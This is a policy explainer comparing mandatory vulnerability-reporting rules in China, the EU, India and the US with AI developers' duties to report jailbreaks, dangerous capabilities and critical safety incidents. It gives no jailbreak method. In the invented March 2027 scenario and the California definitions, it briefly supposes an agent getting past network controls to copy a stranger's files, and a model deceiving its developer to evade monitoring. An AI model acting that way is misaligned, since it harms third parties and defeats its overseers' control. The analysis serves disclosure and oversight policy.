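# What mandatory software vulnerability reporting teaches about requiring AI developers to report flaws to governments

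## What a duty to report flaws consists of

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. Software makers regularly learn of new ones from their own testers and from outside researchers, and for decades they mostly decided for themselves whom to tell. But China, under rules issued in 2021, and the European Union, under its Cyber Resilience Act, require makers to notify a public body of certain vulnerabilities, often before a fix exists. A reporting mandate is any duty of this kind, whether it covers a flaw, an incident or a capability.

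Governments are now ordering or considering similar mandates for companies that develop AI. Experience with software may help them decide whether a developer should have to report a jailbreak (an input or method that makes a model do what its safeguards exist to prevent) or test results showing that its model could help someone cause severe harm. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI "breakouts", and that governments want this to change. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that, as of mid-September 2026, the United States had no broad legal requirement to publicly disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that had not yet caused concrete harm.

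Many developers run voluntary reporting channels for outside researchers, but coverage is limited. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% addressed AI security in their documents. Flaws that break conventional security goals, such as keeping data private, were in scope 91% of the time, but jailbreaks were in scope only 27% of the time, so a developer may well not want a researcher's report of one.

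### How disclosure works without a mandate

Mandates build on a voluntary practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which someone who finds a vulnerability tells the product's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. According to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*, the vulnerability is kept secret at first because knowledge of it can help attackers if the people running the software cannot protect themselves.

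CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* divides coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) into phases and roles. Suppose a researcher, called the "finder", discovers an error that lets outsiders read other people's files in a file-transfer program. The researcher privately sends the maker a report. If the maker does not answer, or if the error affects several makers' products, the researcher can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which contacts the companies and organises a joint response. The maker checks that the report is correct and ranks it against other reports. It then writes and tests a patch, and the researcher may confirm that the patch works. The parties then publish an advisory, and the organisations that run the program install the patch.

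Researchers sometimes publish a flaw without the maker's consent. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes how researchers at Google found a way to make ChatGPT repeat its training data, told OpenAI privately, waited the customary 90 days and then published. The prospect of publication is researchers' main leverage, and publishing is their only recourse if a maker refuses to accept that a problem exists.

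A mandate adds the government as a recipient in this process. Where the law covers any known vulnerability, the notice is usually due soon after the maker receives or confirms the report, before the patch is written. If the law covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are using, the notice may be due at any point, even after publication, because many users install patches late and remain exposed. In both cases, the government receives information that the voluntary process would have limited to people able to act on it. The government may use this information to warn operators of power stations or press a slow maker to act, but the information can also leak from the government.

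A reporting mandate differs from a rule that makes organisations accept reports. Cattell and colleagues list several rules of the second kind. For instance, US civilian agencies must have vulnerability disclosure policies, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device companies to have disclosure programmes. Those rules strengthen the voluntary process without changing how information flows.

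The voluntary process has a fairly good record. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that disclosure practices developed over some 40 years and in many cases helped shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. But that finding concerns coordination between the people who find flaws and the software's makers, and it does not show that compulsory reports to the state shorten the time further.

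### Four things a law can make reportable

A law can require reports of known flaws, flaws that someone is exploiting, incidents, or measured capabilities. Public debate often does not distinguish between them. The examples below are invented but realistic.

| Reportable matter | Software example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | A tester finds an error in a file-transfer program, and no sign of an attack | A tester finds a jailbreak that works reliably, and no sign of misuse |
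| Exploited flaw | Server logs show an intruder using the error to copy a customer's files | Account records show a user relying on the jailbreak to obtain malware |
| Incident | Criminals lock a hospital's files and operations stop | A model under test gets into another company's computers |
| Measured capability | A security firm's test tool proves able to break into a common industrial controller unaided | An evaluation shows that a model can find and exploit flaws in power-grid software by itself |

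The categories overlap less than they seem to. An incident can happen without a flaw in anyone's product. The criminals at the hospital, for example, may have used a stolen password. Incident reports can also leave out what an engineer would want to know. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) points out that draft standards for AI incident reports build on a template from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The template has 29 fields on matters such as who suffered harm and how. None focuses on the attacker or the weakness the attacker used, so a government could collect thousands of these reports and still be unable to tell developers what to repair.

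A capability is different because a model may have it while working as designed. Skill at finding software errors, for example, is useful to both defenders and attackers. A jailbreak is a failure of the safeguards that restrict users' access to a model's capabilities, so its seriousness depends on what those capabilities are. A jailbreak that is a nuisance on a weak model could be a grave problem on a strong one.

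*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) offers the fullest design for capability reports, with a structure borrowed from coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Finders, who may be developers, outside evaluators or government testers, send evidence to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders" who can act on them. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure on its own. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. CISA verifies the result while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then use the model to find weak points across several sectors so they can be patched. When a hostile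 state builds a comparable model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

The example is hypothetical, and O'Brien and colleagues say it ends well only if hostile actors either do not yet know that the capability exists or lack access to a system that has it. A capability report therefore gains time, and how much depends on how soon another developer catches up.

Most reporting duties on AI developers so far concern incidents. As Bieringer and colleagues read it, the EU's AI Act calls for reports of incidents, defined by their harm and impact, but doesn't require details of their security-related origins. The main American exception was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required reporting on the capabilities of the most advanced models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

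### Why "flaw" and not "vulnerability"

The word "vulnerability" is too narrow for AI, and Cattell and colleagues proposed "flaw" instead. The official catalogue of software vulnerabilities covers weaknesses that damage a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model that marks down applicants from one group damages none of these. Even plain security cases fit the catalogue badly. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a way past a malware detector built on machine learning, CERT/CC issued a note about it, but the problem never received a number in the catalogue.

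Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Under their scheme, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the developer publishes a document stating the model's purpose and known limits. A user who believes the model's behaviour is inconsistent with that document submits sample inputs and outputs. The developer accepts or rejects the report, and an independent panel hears appeals. The panel is needed because models routinely make mistakes, and many cases fall between an expected error, such as one spam message slipping through a filter, and a flaw, such as a repeatable method for getting any message through.

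This definition is sensible for voluntary disclosure, but it would be an awkward trigger for a legal duty to report, because a developer that promises little in its document would automatically have few flaws. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a model released with "no protections", for which attacks through its instructions would be out of scope. They try to limit the problem by extending a model's scope to uses that have become common. Later work has moved away from the developer's own statement of purpose. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts as a flaw any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. From here on, "AI flaw" means any condition in an AI system that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour, whether or not it is a security vulnerability.

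### The parts of a mandate

Every reporting mandate has to settle the same few matters, even if only vaguely. One is the trigger, the fact or event that makes a report due. Lawmakers can define it with a broad principle ("report serious risks") or an exact rule with listed thresholds. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, argue that exact rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. For advanced AI, they would start mostly with principles, under close supervision, and add rules as regulators learn. That advice assumes developers can tolerate uncertainty about what the law requires. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom said existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The researchers expect vagueness to cause both over-reporting and under-reporting,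 because companies afraid of liability may report everything, and companies unsure whether legal protection covers a given report may hold it back.

The deadline for giving notice needs a starting point as well as a length. In CERT/CC's phases, a maker receives a report and then validates it. If the deadline runs from receipt, makers will quickly report some flaws that turn out not to exist. Starting it at validation instead gives makers a reason to validate slowly.

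A duty to report also specifies a recipient, the government body to which the report must go. This could be a cybersecurity agency, an AI regulator, or a ministry with close ties to the intelligence services, and the choice strongly affects what happens to the report. Rules on permitted use are meant to limit this by setting whether the recipient may use the report only to help fix the flaw and protect users, or may also pass it to intelligence agencies, the military or the police. Diversion is the use of a report for intelligence, military or police purposes.

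Confidentiality protects the reporter, and some schemes add a safe harbour, which is a promise that a person who reports or researches in good faith will not be punished or sued for it. A company faces a penalty if it fails to report, or reports late or falsely.

These choices interact, so copying a single clause from software law into AI law can go wrong. A short deadline means the recipient learns about more flaws before they are fixed, so limits on how it may use that information matter more. A heavy penalty combined with a vague reporting trigger encourages developers to file many trivial reports that someone has to read.

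### Where AI flaws differ from software flaws

In spring 2025, CERT/CC took two jailbreaks through the disclosure process it uses for software. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) reports that one worked on the services of eight companies and the other on those of seven, with almost no change in wording. CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April, so most had 50 days to respond and X had 17. Some companies altered their services to block the jailbreaks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek replied that it considered the jailbreak it had examined a traditional one, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture.

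Although the process appeared to work, blocking two jailbreaks achieves less than patching two software errors. A software vulnerability usually sits at an identifiable place in the code, and it is gone once the maker corrects that place and users install the correction. Makers can address some broad classes of software weakness only in part, and the same is true of most flaws in models. According to Bieringer and colleagues, attackers often have dozens or even hundreds of ways to compute a harmful change to an input, and they tend to respond to each new defence by searching for inputs it doesn't cover. Cattell and colleagues add that the remedy may be to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose, and that a problem cured in one version can return in the next. A developer can therefore make a model harder to misuse without ever fully fixing it.

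Much of software disclosure depends on the patch, which ends the period of secrecy and gives lawmakers an obvious point at which to require a final report. Bieringer and colleagues say it is still an open question how to disclose AI flaws responsibly when no fix may come. They suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which developers can use to harden the next version. This makes disclosure a form of regular maintenance, and a law written for single flaws with a beginning and an end would suit it poorly.

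The two 2025 jailbreaks also differed from software vulnerabilities in that they worked on models competing companies had trained separately. Software vulnerabilities often spread through a borrowed component that many programs include. AI products can share a model in a similar way, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could recur in dozens of products built on the same technology. In both cases, the owner of the shared part can repair it at the source. The jailbreaks involved no shared part with a single owner, so each company had to be told about the problem and find its own defence.

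Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Whoever finds the flaw therefore has to notify each company separately, using a different form each time. Longpre and colleagues built a system, FLARE-AI, that sends one report to all the recipients the finder selects. These can include CERT/CC, whose staff can then arrange disclosure with other affected companies.

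A government recipient could do the same job with legal force, which is a better argument for mandatory reporting in AI than it was in software. But the mandate would have to let the recipient warn other developers. If it only requires each developer to report on its own model, a company can comply fully while its rivals remain exposed and the government holds a method that works on all of them.

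## What the Chinese and European software rules require

China requires makers to report a vulnerability in their products within 48 hours of discovering it, even if no attacker has used it. The European Union requires a report only once the maker knows that an attacker has used the vulnerability or that a severe incident has affected the product's security.

In a hypothetical case, a Dutch company makes a file-transfer program and sells it in the Netherlands, Germany and China. At 9:00 on Monday 2 November, a researcher emails the company and shows that an error in the program lets outsiders read other people's files. There is no sign of an attack, and the company needs almost three weeks to write and test a patch.

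### China: every vulnerability, within 48 hours

The Dutch company has until 9:00 on Wednesday to tell China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about the error. Article 7 of the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities requires this. The ministry issued the regulations in July 2021 with the country's internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and they took effect that September. Before then, according to Cary and Del Rosso's *Sleight of hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, the Chinese government received only the vulnerabilities that people chose to give it. The regulations added those that companies find in their own products and those that researchers report to companies.

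Sources disagree about who must report. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* says the duty falls on vendors and covers every vulnerability report they receive. Cary and Del Rosso interpret the duty as binding any company that does business in China and covering the products it uses as well as those it makes. On that reading, a Shanghai bank that found the error in the Dutch program would have to tell the ministry. Cary and Del Rosso add that researchers who find vulnerabilities in other companies' code also seem to have this duty, judging by the regulators' suspension of a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business in 2021. On either reading, the Dutch company must report the error because it makes the program.

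The start of the 48 hours is also slightly unclear. Cary and Del Rosso count from discovery, and The Record counts from the bug report. Neither mentions extra time to check whether the report is correct.

Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, told The Record that makers must give the ministry all the technical details of a vulnerability, and he called this the most troubling part of the law. If the Dutch company releases its patch on 20 November, the ministry will have held a description of how to get into customers' files for 16 days.

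The regulations also restrict researchers. If the person who found the error works in China, she may not publish details before a patch is available unless she coordinates with the maker and the ministry. She may not exaggerate how serious the error is or publish code that shows how to exploit it. Article 9 also forbids her to give details to anyone overseas except product makers. She can write to the Dutch company, but if it ignores her, she cannot give the details to a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC.

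This weakens researchers' main leverage over makers, the prospect of publication. The regulations partly replace it with penalties for makers that fail to patch. The state, rather than the researcher, then decides how hard to press a maker that is slow to release a patch.

Other articles help companies learn of vulnerabilities. Organisations must set up a way to receive vulnerability reports, keep logs for at least six months, and register their reporting platforms with the ministry. The regulations also encourage makers to pay rewards for reports. These provisions resemble rules elsewhere that require organisations to accept reports from researchers, but in China makers must pass everything they receive this way to the ministry within two days.

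### Routes out of the ministry's database

The Dutch company files its report on the ministry's Cybersecurity Threat and Vulnerability Information Sharing Platform. Cary and Del Rosso found that the platform is open only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Beijing time and only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number, so the company needs someone in China to file. The platform has five databases, which cover general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made products that the government uses, internet-connected vehicles, and mobile applications.

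The ministry does not publish the vulnerabilities it receives, but the regulations require it to share them with a notification centre at the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team.

CNCERT/CC runs the China National Vulnerability Database, which is meant to help defend computer networks. Thirty-eight support organisations help defenders use its data. The data also goes to a group of "technology collaboration organisations", which are supposed to build it into security services for their customers. Cary and Del Rosso found that this group includes the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Other members are Beijing Topsec, a contractor to the Chinese military, and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defence. The Dutch company's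 report can therefore pass from the industry ministry to CNCERT/CC and on to an intelligence service through ordinary, documented channels. These channels alone do not prove that anyone uses the reports for spying.

Companies may also link the industry ministry's databases to the Ministry of State Security. The intelligence service has its own vulnerability database, and its member companies must supply it with vulnerabilities every year. Cary and Del Rosso obtained membership lists for four of the industry ministry's five databases and identified 103 companies, 48 of which also contributed to the intelligence service's database. They could not establish which members, if any, can read other companies' reports.

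It is unclear how much of this information reaches the makers who could use it. CNCERT/CC's database for industrial control systems published a few hundred vulnerabilities a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso conclude that makers of industrial systems are probably not receiving reports from the ministry, because if they were, they would have released patches and the database would then have published the vulnerabilities. At least one foreign company submitted its own vulnerabilities to the ministry but received none that other people had found in its products, and it saw reports from China fall significantly.

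This evidence is suggestive but thin. A count of publications cannot show whether the ministry kept reports to itself or researchers found or reported fewer vulnerabilities after 2021. The ministry does help some makers with repairs, through a team at its mobile application database.

### The EU: only after an attack or a severe incident

In the EU, the Dutch company does not have to report the error on 4 November. Its duties are set out in *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act. Most of the Act applies from December 2027, but its reporting rules, in Article 14, have applied since 11 September 2026. Makers must report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in their products, meaning one that reliable evidence shows an attacker has used on a system without the owner's permission. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points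 out that a vulnerability, however serious, does not trigger the duty by itself. The company may still report the error voluntarily under Article 15, which lets anyone report vulnerabilities, threats, incidents and near misses.

The position changes on Monday 9 November, when a German customer sends the company server logs that show a stranger copying its files. The security team studies the logs, and by 15:00 on Tuesday it is reasonably certain that the intruder used the error. The company now has to make three submissions:

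- An early warning is due within 24 hours, by 15:00 on Wednesday 11 November. It can be very short, but it should name the EU countries where the company knows the program is available.
- A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of the same starting point, by 15:00 on Friday 13 November. It gives general information about the product, the exploit and the vulnerability, along with any steps that the company has taken or that users can take. The company also indicates how sensitive it considers the information.
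- A final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. If the patch of 20 November is the first remedy, the deadline is 4 December. The report describes the vulnerability, its severity and its impact, gives details of the patch, and includes whatever the company knows about the attacker.

The notification needs to give only the "general nature" of the vulnerability and the exploit. The full description comes in the final report, once users can protect themselves. Before the patch, European authorities may therefore know considerably less about the vulnerability than the Chinese ministry does, even though an attack is under way.

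The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, so a maker that never produces one never has to file the report. The authorities can still request intermediate reports on the maker's progress. Under a literal reading, if attackers exploit a vulnerability that the maker patched long ago, the deadline would have passed before the maker had anything to report.

Severe incidents have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, but the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification, whether or not there is a fix. The term "severe" is broader than it sounds. It covers any incident that harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, and any that could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. If intruders broke into the server from which the Dutch company sends updates, the company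 would have to report it even if the program had no vulnerability and the intruders had not yet tampered with an update.

### One platform, several recipients

The Dutch company files all its reports through the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), and ENISA can normally see it at the same time. A maker reports to the CSIRT of the country where it mainly takes decisions about its products' cybersecurity, which here is the Netherlands. A maker with no establishment in the EU reports in the country of its authorised representative or, if it has none, that of its importer, then that of its distributor, and finally the country with the most users. An American company could therefore end up reporting to a small country's CSIRT because its representative has an office there.

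The Dutch CSIRT must pass the notification without delay to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the company has said the program is available, although it may wait in exceptional circumstances. It also gives market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, the information they need. ENISA may inform the network that manages large cyber crises in the EU. Once a fix exists and the company agrees, ENISA adds the vulnerability to a public European database.

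The company must also tell the affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the vulnerability and how to protect themselves. If the company is too slow, the CSIRT may tell them instead. In the example, the German customer already knows about the attack, but a warning would let other customers switch off the file-sharing function while they wait for the patch.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says makers "report only once", but that applies only to reports under this Act. Addleshaw Goddard lists three other EU laws that may require a report of the same event, with different thresholds and recipients. For example, if the intruder had taken personal data from the Dutch company's own servers, the company would probably also have to report to the data protection authority within 72 hours. A bank has to report a major technology incident to its financial regulator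 within four hours of classifying it as major. The Commission has proposed one entry point for all these reports, but would leave the thresholds and deadlines unchanged.

### When a maker "becomes aware"

All the early EU deadlines depend on when the maker "becomes aware" of the attack or incident. Article 14 does not define the phrase. In the example, the company could have counted from Monday, when the customer sent the logs, or from Tuesday, when the security team finished studying them.

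Under guidance that the Commission published on 27 July 2026, a maker becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, so the Dutch company's deadlines run from Tuesday. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the Commission wants makers to read the phrase consistently with existing EU texts, including guidelines on reporting personal data breaches. Those guidelines allow a company a short investigation before it counts as aware.

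The Commission's guidance is more forgiving than the Chinese rule, because a maker can rule out false alarms before it reports. But it also gives the maker a reason to assess slowly, and outsiders can't easily tell if it does. Addleshaw Goddard advises makers to decide in advance who makes the assessment and to record the reasons, including when they decide not to report. The firm also warns that a customer complaint or a media report "starts the clock". Under the Commission's test, though, such news starts the assessment, and the 24 hours begin when the assessment is done.

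When the reporting platform opened in September, its form had no field for when a maker became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). For severe incidents, it recorded the time of detection instead. The authorities could therefore see when a report arrived but not whether it was late, and makers had to rely on their own records to show that they had met the deadline. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page notes an upgrade on 4 November, which may have changed this.

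The guidance is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the phrase means. Enforcement authorities will probably follow the Commission's reading until the court rules.

### Which products the EU duty covers

The reporting duty covers older products than the rest of the Act does, including those that went on sale before the Act applied. Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the July guidance, the duty continues after a maker has stopped supporting a product. A company may therefore have to report an attack on a ten-year-old router that it has no obligation to repair. But a maker does not have to report exploitation of a vulnerability if it already knew about that exploitation before 11 September 2026.

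For a vulnerability in a component that someone else wrote, the guidance calls for a report only if attackers have exploited it in the maker's own product. If the Dutch company's error were in such a component, a competitor using the same component would not have to report it until someone exploited it in the competitor's program. The competitor could still hear of the problem through other channels. From December 2027, makers will also have to tell whoever maintains a component about vulnerabilities they find in it.

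The Act covers software that people install or run on their own systems, along with any remote processing the product needs to work. It generally leaves out software that people use only through a web browser. This boundary matters for AI because the same model is often available both ways. A chatbot on a website seems to fall outside Article 14, while the developer's phone app, including the servers it depends on, would probably be covered.

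### The rules side by side

India and the United States have also written reporting mandates, but theirs concern incidents and not vulnerabilities. The table compares the four.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who must report | First deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2021 vulnerability regulations | Discovery of a vulnerability, exploited or not | Makers of network products; on a broader reading, companies that use them too | 48 hours after discovery | Industry ministry | Applies since September 2021 |
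| EU, Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | Makers of software and connected devices | 24 hours after becoming aware | National CSIRT and ENISA | Applies since September 2026 |
| India, 2022 directions | A cyber incident of a listed kind | Companies, service providers, data centres and government bodies | 6 hours after noticing it or hearing of it | CERT-In, the national response team | Applies since June 2022 |
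| US, Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | A qualifying cyber incident or a ransom payment | Covered critical infrastructure organisations | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | Final rule still under White House review on 10 November 2026 |

The EU's first deadline is shorter than China's, but China learns of vulnerabilities earlier because its deadline starts earlier. In the Dutch case, the Chinese ministry receives the details on 4 November, and the Dutch CSIRT gets its first warning a week later. If nobody had attacked, no European authority would have been entitled to a report. A company that sells in both markets can therefore be required to tell the Chinese government about a weakness in European networks without being required to tell any European government.

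Cary and Del Rosso considered whether the United States should demand the same reports and called the idea useless. They argue that the US government has neither the authority nor the ability to defend private networks, and that makers patch too quickly for the reports to help much. They cite the security firm Mandiant, which measured nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019. Their argument is weaker for software that takes months to repair, because a government would then have time to warn the operators of important systems.

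The Indian and American mandates would not close this gap, because they apply mainly to organisations that suffer attacks. If the intruder had copied files from an Indian customer, that customer would have had six hours to report the incident. An American water utility might have 72 hours once CIRCIA applies. Neither rule would require the Dutch company to disclose the error that allowed the attack, and the victim may not know about it.

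CIRCIA is also behind schedule. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for a final one. It then aimed for September 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026), and sent a draft to the White House on 1 October. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (October 2026) notes that the draft is not public, so it is unclear how much CISA changed after companies objected to the proposal. Many of the comments asked for a narrower scope, less burden and closer alignment with other federal rules, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

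Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else. In November, CISA revised the reporting form. It now covers whether an incident involved malware, hacking, deception or an insider, and describes the attacker's behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of techniques. CISA expects this to help it recognise when separate incidents belong to one campaign.

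## What AI developers must report now

The incidents that AI developers in the United States and the EU must report are mostly those that have already harmed someone. A few rules also require developers to report the results of risk assessments, so a government may learn of a dangerous capability earlier. These laws barely address jailbreaks, although the White House plans a federal reporting process meant to cover them.

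An invented company helps to show what each rule covers. It has its headquarters in San Francisco, earns $2 billion a year and sells access to its most advanced model in the United States and the EU. Three things happen there in March 2027, after the New York and Illinois laws have joined California's:

- On Monday 1 March, a tester finds a jailbreak that reliably gets the model to explain how to make a biological weapon.
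- On Monday 8 March, an evaluation shows that the model can break into a power grid's control software without human help.
- On Monday 15 March, during a test, an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) gets past the company's network controls and copies files from a stranger's server.

Nobody suffers an injury, and the company sees no sign that anyone has misused the model.

### California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger

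The company probably doesn't have to report any of the three events to California as an incident. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Incident reporting applies to all frontier developers, though some of the law's other duties apply only to "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million.

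Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

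"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a bank might fall outside the definition, however much it cost, if a criminal closely supervised the model throughout.

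Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone is harmed. The break-in on 15 March would qualify if the agent had deceived the company to get past its controls and the deception showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, but not if the agent had simply found a badly configured connection. The jailbreak and the power-grid result fit none of the four descriptions.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. But this shorter deadline still applies only to critical safety incidents. If thieves copied the model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, neither deadline would apply.

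The report can be brief. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. The Office could therefore receive a report that satisfies the law and still know too little to warn other developers about the same weakness.

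A separate duty could alert the state to the power-grid result earlier. Large frontier developers must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. If the company considers what might go wrong when its staff use the model, the grid result should appear in that summary. But the summary might arrive months after the evaluation, and the company has considerable freedom over what it assesses. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, so the state and the public would learn of the remaining risks at the same time.

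The law also forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Those employees would be protected if they reported the grid result, though the company itself has no duty to report it promptly.

The California Legislature wrote in its findings that timely incident reports let the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. But the law does not count a newly discovered capability as an incident, so the state must rely on the periodic summaries to learn of one. The Attorney General enforces the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Merken and Scarcella.

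### New York and Illinois: 72 hours from 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both acts take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, they use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, and no AI breakout had clearly met that definition by the end of November 2026.

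Suppose the agent in the March break-in did deceive the company, and the company concludes at 9:00 on Monday 15 March that the event meets the definition. Its reports to New York and Illinois would be due by 9:00 on Thursday, and its report to California by 30 March.

New York's governor approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed its final amendment in March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk says reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that this office can make rules, so it may settle details the legislature left open.

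New York can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. A developer might then meet its legal reporting duty in New York by following a federal procedure, even one that is voluntary at the federal level.

Developers have some time to investigate before New York's 72-hour reporting period begins. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, written before the final amendment, describes the period as running from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. California's reporting period runs from discovery. The difference could matter if a company takes several days to establish whether an agent acted deceptively.

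In Illinois, developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. They have 72 hours to do so, or 24 if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two states' laws. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

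Illinois has also added a check on whether companies report what they should. It is the first of the three states to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028 and, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, cover the company's internal controls and its substantial compliance with the act. The company must send the state a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. The state could therefore learn of an unreported incident that an auditor finds, though probably long after the deadline for reporting it.

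### The EU: prompt reports, with deadlines in a voluntary code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". By default, these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must track serious incidents, document them, and report relevant information and possible remedies "without undue delay". Reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

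An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's definition of a serious incident still depends on harm, but the harm can be much smaller than in California. Suppose a criminal uses the jailbreak of 1 March to write malware that locks a hospital's files and causes one patient's death. The death alone makes this a serious incident in the EU. It would probably not be a critical safety incident in California, because one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe and the developer did not lose control of its model.

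The Act gives no number of days. The Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills this gap for companies that sign its safety and security chapter. The first report is due within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
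- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

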